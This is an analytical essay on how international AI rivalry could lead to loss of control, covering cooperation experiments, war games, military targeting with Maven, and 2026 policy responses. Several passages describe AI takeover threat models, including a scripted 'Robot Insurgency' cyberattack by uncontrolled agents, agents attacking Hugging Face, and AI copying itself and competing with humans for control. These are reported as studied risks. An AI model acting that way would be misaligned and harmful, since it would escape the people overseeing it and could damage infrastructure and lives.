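| Size of the loss | 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Location of the threshold | 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
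| Both | 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

In the last two versions, a computerised spinning wheel set the threshold after the students bought their chips, with every value in the range equally likely. Four of the 20 groups in these versions had bought enough chips to have a 7–20% chance of escaping the loss, but all four suffered it.

The incentives explain most of this. If the threshold is 150 and everyone else buys 15 chips, a student who leaves out one expensive chip saves €1 but loses €15.05. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. With the usual 5 cents added, a €1 chip returns 20 cents to the buyer but €2 to the group. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

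The failure did not show in the pledges. When only the threshold's location was uncertain, students pledged slightly more chips than when they knew it (15.8 on average, against 14.7), but 82% of them then bought fewer than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98% kept their pledges.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but the students knew the loss would be at least €10. The result may not apply to AI, because experts disagree about how bad a loss of control would be, and some doubt that there is any catastrophe to avoid.

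### How narrow the uncertainty has to be

In a second study, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the width of the range while keeping its centre at 150 chips. An expensive chip is worth buying for selfish reasons if

15/width + 0.05 ≥ 1,

so cooperation should be possible when the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips, and should collapse when it is wider.

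| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average chips bought | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 154 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 117 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 113 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down, as the theory predicted, when the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 chips to 20. The six groups that fell short of 155 chips in the 145–155 version still had a 30–80% chance of avoiding the loss. In the 140–160 version no group had any chance, because even the best one stopped at 139 chips.

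Better knowledge of a threshold may therefore achieve very little until it is quite precise. When the range narrowed from 100 chips to 20, groups bought 40 more chips on average, but this saved none of them. The evidence is a little thinner than the table suggests, because only the middle three rows are new and the other two reuse the 2012 results.

How precisely players need to know the threshold depends on the stakes. If each student had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, cooperation would have been possible under the same formula even with a range of 100 to 200. States that feared extinction might tolerate much more uncertainty than the students did. But holding back could mean giving up a chance to dominate their rivals, which is a bigger sacrifice than a €1 chip. The prediction depends on the ratio of the potential loss to the sacrifice, which nobody knows for AI.

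### When the damage is gradual

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change*, had another 100 students play without any threshold. Each chip bought still earned everyone 5 cents, so each missing chip meant a small, certain loss for the group. Groups bought an average of 49 chips, compared with 77 for groups that faced an uncertain threshold. Of the students who played without a threshold, 8% said they had trusted the others "very much" to keep their pledges, compared with 47% of those who faced a known threshold.

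Students showed the least restraint when the danger was gradual, but the total danger was also smaller in that version, so either could explain the result. Full cooperation was worth only €4 to each student in the gradual version, compared with €14 when there was an uncertain threshold. A fair test would have spread the same €15 loss over many small steps.

The version with a threshold between 100 and 200 is a better guide to a gradual *risk* of catastrophe, because each missing chip in that range made the disaster slightly more likely. If the risk of losing control of AI rises in this way, the discouraging result is the relevant one.

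### Ten rounds and a late warning

Rival states would make many decisions, and could learn more about the danger between one decision and the next. In *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015), groups of six played a game for ten rounds. Hurlstone, White and Newell repeated two versions of that game with new players in Australia and added two more, using 240 people in all (*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*). Each player started with $40 and paid in $0, $2 or $4 a round. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90% of their remaining money.

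The two studies had very similar results. With a known threshold of 120, groups paid an average of €121 in the first study and $119 in the second. With a threshold anywhere from 0 to 240, they paid about 101 in both. Payments fell much less than in the one-round experiments, perhaps because players could watch each other, or because even a small payment gave some protection when the threshold might be close to zero. Groups in the first study did worst when they didn't know how likely each possible threshold was, and anyone trying to locate a threshold in AI doesn't know this either.

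In the two new versions, players started with the widest range and received an unexpected warning halfway through.

| What players knew in the last five rounds | Average paid in | Chance of avoiding the loss at that average |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold between $0 and $240 (no warning) | $101 | 42% |
| Threshold between $84 and $156 | $109 | 35% |
| Threshold between $108 and $132 | $124 | 68% |

Only the narrow warning made groups pay significantly more in the second half. A late warning can therefore revive cooperation, but even the narrow one didn't reliably prevent the loss. The wide warning gave the threshold to within a factor of about two, and METR's time horizons are no more precise.

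There seems to be no universal standard for how precise a warning must be. The narrow warning range was as wide, relative to the threshold, as the 135–165 range in the earlier experiment, where cooperation collapsed.

Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an experiment by Manfred Milinski and others in which groups had to reach an intermediate target by the middle of the game. This requirement modestly improved their chances of reaching the final target. Rivals in AI might similarly find it easier to keep to a series of interim limits than to a single distant one.

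### From ten students to two states

The basic incentive in the experiments should carry over to rival states. A small sacrifice is much easier to justify when it clearly prevents a disaster than when it only makes one slightly less likely. Most of the other conditions in the experiments were different from those that states face.

Two players would probably fail less often than a larger group. In the 2012 experiment, two groups failed despite knowing the threshold, each because one student bought far fewer chips than promised. Those were 2 of the 200 students who knew the threshold. If each player has a 1% chance of doing this, a group of ten fails about 10% of the time and a pair about 2%.

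Inequality between states would probably make cooperation harder. The students in Magdeburg all had the same money and faced the same loss, whereas one state may be ahead in AI or less afraid of losing control. In an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and others, the rules made poor players pay in the first three rounds and rich players pay nothing. Once everyone could choose how much to pay, the rich still paid much less than the poor. Letting players exchange pledges made groups far more likely to avoid disaster, because the rich could offer to make up the difference.

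The largest difference is that a student who held back chips gained only the price of those chips, while a state that refused to cooperate might gain a military lead. With a threshold of exactly 150, a private prize of more than €14.05 for leaving out one expensive chip would have made cheating worthwhile for a student, even though it ruined the group. The success with known thresholds is therefore weak evidence about a race in which the dangerous step also brings the greatest reward.

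Students also had to pay to prevent a disaster, whereas states would have to stop themselves from causing one. Experiments with a shared resource are closer to the states' situation. Each player takes as much as they like, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds the supply. *On the Provision of Public Goods* cites evidence that when people are less sure how large the supply is, they tend to overestimate it and so take too much. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, this effect appears only when the uncertainty increases greatly.

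Finally, the students could believe what the experimenters told them about the threshold, whereas a government might suspect that a rival's warning about AI was a trick to slow it down.

The experiments are best treated as evidence that the theory describes real people reasonably well when its assumptions hold. They don't show how ministers would behave with a country at stake. Students playing for €15 may be more careless than ministers, or less subject to fear and pride.

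They also suggest what might work when nobody can locate the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties that make restraint worthwhile for each country individually, like the trade restrictions that enforced the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In the version with a threshold between 100 and 200, a fine of more than 80 cents for each missing expensive chip would have been enough. Such a fine would require somebody to count the chips, and states can count data centres more easily than advances in AI.

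### War games about AI

Since 2019, a group of academics has been developing Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which people act out the future of AI with cards and dice. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the games support the worry that competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. The facilitators have also found that players try to accumulate researchers, computing power and data, and that disrupting the supply of chips slows AI but doesn't stop it.

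MIRI describes a similar pattern in tabletop games based on the *AI 2027* scenario and in one it calls Superintelligence Rising (probably Intelligence Rising). Players acting for the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both projects continued more slowly, and the situation was stable. The essay's author had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development, but stressed that the sample was limited.

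The finding that players chose secret sabotage is more informative about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction than the finding that sabotage only slowed their rivals. Players chose sabotage themselves, under pressure, but how much damage it did depended largely on the rules or the facilitator. If a facilitator decides that a cyberattack delays a project by two months, repeating the game won't show whether a real attack would stop it.

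RAND's exercises are instead about how a government should respond once a crisis has started. Rich Girven reports that RAND ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. Each run lasted two hours, and players spent more than 1,400 hours in total, which implies about 13 players a run. RAND asks the players to act as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response.

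*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a scenario that had been run four times, in which AI agents that nobody controls have launched a cyberattack. RAND Europe has used the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet ministers in each session (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

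These players have far more relevant experience than students in Magdeburg. But the loss of control in Robot Insurgency is scripted, so the players can't prevent it by holding back. The exercise can show whether officials know whom to call and what they would try to shut down. It shows little about whether they would have raced beforehand, or whether there would have been any warning of the danger.

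### What the rules decide in advance

A war game can't show whether control over AI would be lost suddenly or gradually, because the designer settles that when writing the rules. Suppose one designer has players roll for catastrophe on each of ten turns, with a 10% chance each time. Another makes the first nine turns safe and sets a 65% chance of catastrophe on the tenth. Both games end in catastrophe about 65% of the time, but players may behave very differently in them.

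The number of AIs in a war game also affects how a loss of control plays out. In one game, the AI side consisted of between one and four systems with different instructions. A commenter objected that there would really be thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals. A coordinated takeover is easy to stage with one powerful AI, while a game with a million AIs with conflicting goals would look more like a series of accidents.

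The instructions given to players can also shape the outcome. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, War on the Rocks, 2026) describes a war game in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. An earlier study had suggested that models escalate because they learned from texts full of reasoning about escalation. League and Dawson suspect that they escalate because of the goals a designer sets. Their game set no goals and let players make any move they liked, but they ran it too few times to tell which explanation was right. Goals might affect human players in the same way, and players whom a facilitator tells to win an AI race will probably race.

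The small number of runs is a problem for human games as well. If all four runs of a game ended in a truce, the true rate of truces could still be as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. Facilitators also tend to change the rules between runs, which makes it harder to know what caused a difference in results.

War games could still show how experienced officials behave when they *believe* the danger is sharp or gradual. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* offers a model. In 2023, the Washington think tank ran crisis games as a randomised trial, using players with at least ten years of national security experience. It varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI and compared their decisions.

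The same design could assign officials at random to a game with a known threshold, an uncertain one or a gradual risk, while keeping the total danger and the prize for winning the same. Ten runs of each game would take 30 sessions, fewer than RAND held in a year. In Magdeburg, eight groups in ten avoided the loss when the threshold was known, and none did when it was very uncertain. Ten runs of each game would be enough to detect a difference that large, but would probably miss one between eight in ten and four in ten.

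## Handing state functions to AI: gradual loss of national control

A state could lose control of AI by letting it take over the work of officers, tax inspectors and legislators until nobody could do that work without it. This could happen even if the state never built more powerful AI than it already has. Competition pushes firms into this kind of dependence, and rival states put similar pressure on each other.

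### When human review becomes a handicap

Suppose two armies use AI to find targets, and each has to decide whether an officer must check every target before a strike. If both check, each gets 50 points. An army that skips the check acts faster, which lets it take 10 points from its rival. But it also loses 6 points on average because it makes more mistakes, such as hitting a hospital or its own troops.

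| This army's choice | Rival checks | Rival doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Check | 50 | 40 |
| Don't check | 54 | 44 |

Each army does better by skipping the check, whatever its rival does, so both skip it and get 44 instead of 50. Commanders may also worry about their careers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that turning down a faster system can look irresponsible.

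This is a prisoner's dilemma, but it differs from a race to superintelligence because each army suffers for its own mistakes. If those mistakes lost an army 12 points instead of 6, checking would be better whatever the rival did (50 against 48 if the rival checks, 40 against 38 if it doesn't), and neither army would need the other to promise to check. But if both governments believe the figure is 6 when it is 12, both skip the check and end up with 38 instead of 50.

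### From advice to automatic action

The check can also disappear gradually without anyone deciding to drop it. This table shows the choice of military targets at four stages, using invented figures.

| Stage | What the officer does | Time per target | Targets rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Compares the AI's suggestion with other sources | 1 hour | 15% |
| Recommendation | Reads a file that the AI has put together | 10 minutes | 4% |
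| Nominal approval | Approves a list | 20 seconds | 0.1% |
| Automatic action | Can stop a strike, if there is time | None | Almost none |

The written rule that an officer must approve every target could stay the same through the first three stages. Authority formally passes to the AI at the last stage, but in practice it has already passed once approval is nominal, because the officer has neither the time nor the independent information to reach a different answer. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly argues that the main danger of military AI is people relying on it too much, not autonomy itself.

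Officers would also reject fewer targets if the AI were improving, so the falling rejection rate doesn't show when authority passed to the AI. An army could test whether its officers are still checking the list by slipping in known errors and counting how many they catch.

More accurate AI can weaken human checks on it. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people over-rely on automation more when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose an army's AI gets 10% of targets wrong and the officers checking them miss a fifth of the errors, so 2% of strikes go wrong. Its successor gets only 2% of targets wrong, but the officers have stopped looking closely and miss nine errors in ten. Now 1.8% of strikes go wrong, slightly fewer than before, but the army has almost no human control left over its strikes.

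Staffing also affects how much control people keep. The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and helps officers identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, 20 people in an American army corps used it to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If each group had to handle 1,000 targets a day in 12-hour shifts, the larger one could spend 24 hours of staff time on each target and the smaller one about 14 minutes. Many of the 2,000 wouldn't have been checking targets, but some of them might have noticed a mistake.

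### Danzig's roulette

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, warned in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that the American military would repeatedly "lose control of what it creates". The military adopts complex, opaque new technologies to stay ahead of its rivals, and such technologies produce accidents and unforeseen effects. Superiority deters attacks, but it doesn't prevent these accidents.

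Rivals then copy the technology, often with weaker safety standards, and the systems start to affect one another. Danzig expects the risk to rise as these interactions multiply. If any two systems can interact, 10 systems make 45 possible pairs and 20 make 190, so doubling the number of systems roughly quadruples the pairs testers would have to examine. Danzig concludes that we should expect the pursuit of superiority to make losses of control more likely, but that nobody can reliably estimate by how much.

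Danzig thought that keeping "humans in the loop" was of "little and declining benefit". Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), based on an interview with him, explains that people can't independently check a machine that supplies all their information. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence system mistook a British jet for an enemy, the operator didn't override it in time, and both crew members died. The US Army then ordered its Patriot batteries off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched automatic mode back on, and an American pilot died.

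Most of the accidents Danzig had in mind would be deviations, which people can contain. His argument is therefore better evidence that control will often fail than that it will fail permanently. The report's warning about dependence does bear on permanent loss: once a military depends on a technology, it may be unable to regain control, so designers have to plan for recovery from the start.

### What cadets do with bad advice

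Researchers can test whether officers defer to machines. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The members of the public came from nine countries and had taken part in an earlier experiment, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and members of the public in 9.0%.

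Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, cadets gave up a correct answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

The result is encouraging, but cadets aren't serving officers. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers and a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The two surveys were also three years apart.

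The experiment's design is a bigger limit on the result than its sample. Participants identified each aircraft themselves before hearing any advice, and they could see the evidence. Their task resembles the advice stage in the table, where people still have authority. An officer approving a list sees the AI's answer first and may never see the evidence, so the experiment provides little information about nominal approval.

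Ignoring a machine's correct advice can be just as deadly. In 1988 the combat system of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian. The crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down, killing 290 people. In the experiment, cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice, though some of those who kept their first answer may have been confident in it.

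### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). A strike on the first day hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. By late November the Pentagon still hadn't published the findings of its inquiry.

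The school in Minab stood on land that had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) draws on Bloomberg's account of the inquiry. For years, satellite images had shown a playground, separate entrances and a wall between the school and the base. Some analysts had noticed, but the main targeting database still listed the site as military. Officials familiar with the inquiry also blamed rushed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

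The targeting software displayed alerts that old intelligence needed rechecking. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

The role of AI is disputed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision. Both could be right, because a system that worked as designed would recommend a site its database listed as a base, and an officer could then approve it. Whether any such approval was more than a formality depends on how much time the officer had and what the screen showed, neither of which is public.

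If CNN's sources are right, people kept control of the machine but chose a pace that left no time for a check their own software was prompting them to make. An all-human process could have made the same mistake from the same database, but fewer times a day. If one record in 200 is out of date, an army striking 10 targets a day hits a wrong one about every 20 days. At 1,000 targets a day, it hits about five wrong ones daily.

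Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on protecting civilians, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. In the example of the two armies, a government would learn from these checks that its mistakes lose it 12 points, not 6.

The speed may also have been worth less than it seemed. Steven Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. By July the American commander had reportedly said that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November. If acting faster gained an army 4 points rather than 10, mistakes that lost it 6 would be reason enough to keep the check.

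The US military has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This could save lives, because software can compare every target with recent satellite images, which a small staff can't do. It also hands part of the checking to AI, which will miss errors caused by any flaws it shares with the old system.

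### Debt notices in Australia

Governments also delegate when they have no rival to keep up with. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their income. It took each person's yearly earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits, appeared to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming. The scheme sent debt notices with little or no human checking, and recipients had to prove they owed nothing.

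The software did simple arithmetic and was not AI, but authority passed to it in the same way. Officials stopped examining individual cases, and its result stood unless somebody managed to overturn it. The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million.

Australia took control back because the victims could complain, sue and vote, and because the agency could return to its older methods. Even so, it took about four years. Correction would be harder in military targeting, where the records are secret and the victims are usually foreigners.

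### States that need fewer people

Victims' ability to complain, sue and vote might weaken if AI made states less dependent on their citizens' work and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare such states to ones that live on oil revenue. Elections might continue but matter less, and protests might achieve little against a government that could predict the protesters' next moves. A government that uses soldiers to put down a protest also risks some of them refusing, a risk it wouldn't face with machines that obeyed it.

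Such a state might look well run, with less crime and petty corruption and better public services, so citizens might not notice what they were losing.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich. They are better examples of governments that can afford to look after people without giving them much say. Norway is a counterexample, with a great deal of oil and a healthy democracy. It was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change if they are already in place. *Token Taxes* recommends that governments tax AI early for a similar reason, before they lose their incentive to care about their citizens.

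### Human control of nuclear weapons, and of everything else

Armed forces have good reason to keep control of AI, because a general has no use for a weapon that might ignore orders. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that war could push smaller states and armed groups to deploy AI hastily and give it more authority. But they call this speculative, and add that danger could instead make commanders prefer systems they know to be reliable. This preference protects against AI that behaves unpredictably more than against AI that works well enough for people to stop checking it.

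In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This set an important precedent by showing that the two governments could agree on a limit to the military use of AI. It was also a fairly easy promise to make, because a country whose missile submarines can survive an attack and retaliate later gains little from deciding a few minutes sooner.

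Even for nuclear weapons, the 2024 promise covers only the final decision to use them. In September 1983, Soviet satellites appeared to detect five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, and the satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov's job was to assess warnings and report them, not to decide whether to launch. A state could give that job to AI and still keep the promise, leaving its leader a few minutes to act on a warning that no person had checked.

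The commitments on AI in non-nuclear military systems are weaker. By October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed the non-binding, American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, but China had not. The declaration calls for states to train personnel well enough to "mitigate the risk of automation bias" (quoted in Kahn et al.). Training would help, judging by the cadets, but a well-trained officer with 20 seconds per target still can't do much.

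A stronger commitment would require a minimum review time for each target, a second source that doesn't rely on the same database, and a record of both. This would be a much larger sacrifice than the nuclear promise was, because armies have the most to gain from speed in the conventional battles where the rule would apply.

### Rivalry with nothing to sabotage

If states lose control by delegating their functions to AI, rivals would have no separate project to target under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Systems like Maven run throughout an army's headquarters and bases, so an attack on them would be an attack on the army.

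Rivals still have reason to care how much the other side delegates to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests that each state may do best to insist that its *adversary* keep people in charge. If an AI system attacked by mistake, its government would struggle to explain the failure or promise that it wouldn't happen again, and the victim might treat the attack as an act of war.

Suppose some unchecked mistakes look like attacks, so that skipping the check also reduces the rival's score by 5 points. If both armies skip it, each ends up with 39 points, compared with 50 if both check. An agreement to check is now worth more to each of them, but it wouldn't enforce itself, because each army still gains 4 points by skipping.

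The agreement would have to limit how states use AI, because a cap on computing power for training could slow the next generation of models but wouldn't stop an army from giving more authority to the systems it has. But limits on use are much harder to verify. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring the neutrons from its warheads, whereas no instrument can detect whether an officer read a file before approving a strike.

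Limits on use are also easy to abandon. A country that broke a limit on data centres might need years to build new ones, whereas an army can switch from human approval to automatic action in moments, as the Patriot unit did by accident. Even if rivals kept to a limit on use in peacetime, neither could be sure that the other wouldn't drop it as soon as a war began. And because human review slows an army down, a state could reasonably doubt the motives of a rival that asked it to keep that review.

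Some measures need less trust between rivals. A government benefits from testing its own officers with planted errors, whatever its rival does. Danzig also recommends that the United States work with its opponents on shared reporting of accidents and joint plans for handling them. If a rival's system attacked by mistake, an agreed way to report it quickly could give both governments a chance to stop before anyone retaliated.

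## What governments and AI companies have done so far

In September 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and the White House described plans for a hotline to report incidents. A hotline is useful for accidents that people survive and can discuss, which are the kind to expect if control is lost gradually. It would do little about a sudden and permanent loss of control. The agreement is also weak evidence of what either government believes, because a hotline doesn't require them to give up much.

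### Pacing instead of pausing

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Daniel Eth, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car, at least unless people can turn it off. Another commentator liked the idea but didn't know how anyone would measure the speed of AI development to enforce a limit. The case for pacing doesn't depend on whether loss of control would be sudden or gradual, because very fast progress could be dangerous either way.

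Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has come closer to choosing between a sharp threshold and a gradual loss of control. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly building its own successors, and agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and that the possible damage would keep growing from there, which is a worry about rising risk. He also wanted an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability", which sounds like a threshold.

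*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation at the end of November. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block dangerous training as well as releases. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasoning that recursive self-improvement is a broad spectrum, though people often treat it as "a binary". The spectrum runs from AI writing routine code to each AI building its successor without human involvement or understanding, which Amodei thinks no company should attempt. He therefore sees the change as gradual, with most of the danger near the fully automated end, and wants the law to limit how far companies can go.

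This goes further than Amodei's earlier request, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for power to block only the *deployment* of dangerous models. He compared AI to aircraft then, and wanted to save tougher rules for when it looked more like nuclear material. Blocking training makes sense if a model can be dangerous before any customer uses it.

A waiting period before a company can use a new model works even if no one knows where a threshold is, because it slows research most when the new model would speed it up most. Suppose a company has to wait 75 days to use a model that makes research 20% faster than the old one. In those 75 days, the old model does what the new one would have done in 62.5, so the company loses 12.5 days. If the new model would have doubled the pace, the company loses 37.5 days.

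The rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps. In the projections, Lifland generously assumes that the wait would apply to every improvement.

| Measure | Projected delay (median) |
|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |
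| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one model's main training | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment and postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company wanted better security and alignment first. He calls six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 12% of a 12-month lead and 23% of a 6-month one. But Lifland projects only a short delay because Anthropic's other research continues, and thinks the projection is slightly too low.

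The delay fits a belief that risk rises with each generation and that more preparation can reduce it. A company that believed the next model would cross a fatal threshold would be unlikely to resume training in January. The delay is also close to a test of Tan's claim that competitors won't slow down for a danger they all share. In September, Amodei urged every company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. However, he says no incident caused the delay, and a few days' lost progress is too small a sacrifice to be strong evidence against Tan's claim.

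### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the news site Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The last column is an assessment of what each proposal assumes.

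| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Picture it fits |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Neither in particular |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | A checkpoint for each model, with most of the danger after release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Gradual risk, or danger from speed itself |

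Requiring approval before release would do little about automated research, because that research happens inside the company. The SAFE AI Act addresses this, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the length of task AI can do kept doubling every 3.6 months, the current rate according to METR, it would grow 32-fold in that time. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, its limits might not apply until mid-2028, by which time the AI Futures Project expects AI to have automated AI research. An 18-month delay is reasonable if risk grows slowly, but not if a threshold is a year away.

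The Trump administration has relied on voluntary commitments and further study. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that on 29 September the White House secured a safety agreement with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term. Applying it to all AI makes it harder for a legal definition of superintelligence to mark a threshold, because the word no longer singles out a later and more dangerous stage.

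Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force with 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, say its remit reportedly includes how companies report incidents and how Washington responds. The 120-day deadline is consistent with expecting either a sharp threshold or a gradual loss of control, though a government that thought a threshold was weeks away would probably want recommendations sooner.

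### China's warnings and China's rules

Chinese official documents describe a threshold more explicitly than the American measures do. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea to a safety framework that China's internet regulator oversaw in September 2024. The framework said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence.

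In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The analyst Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article didn't call for slowing AI development, and it may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also take the term for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

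China's rules are better suited to a gradual loss of control than to a sudden one. Guidelines issued in May require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and say that users should keep the final decision. These are sensible precautions against mild losses of control, but they depend on somebody still being able to intervene, which might not be possible after the "leap" described in the 2025 framework.

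Other Party publications urge China to speed up. Six months before the warning, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026), published in *Qiushi*, called faster AI development a strategic question for the country. In July, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"; 钟, 2026) accepted that the danger was real but opposed any refusal to develop AI. It blamed the Hugging Face attack on America's market-led approach. In a rare exception, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Party's main newspaper that it would be better to slow down slightly and make AI safe than to rush (人民日报, 2026).

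One reason China warns of an intelligence explosion but hasn't slowed down may be that its own models seem too far behind to cause one. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party journal 红旗文稿, describes China as often a "chaser" that still depends on others for advanced training chips. By this reasoning, the first loss of control would happen in America.

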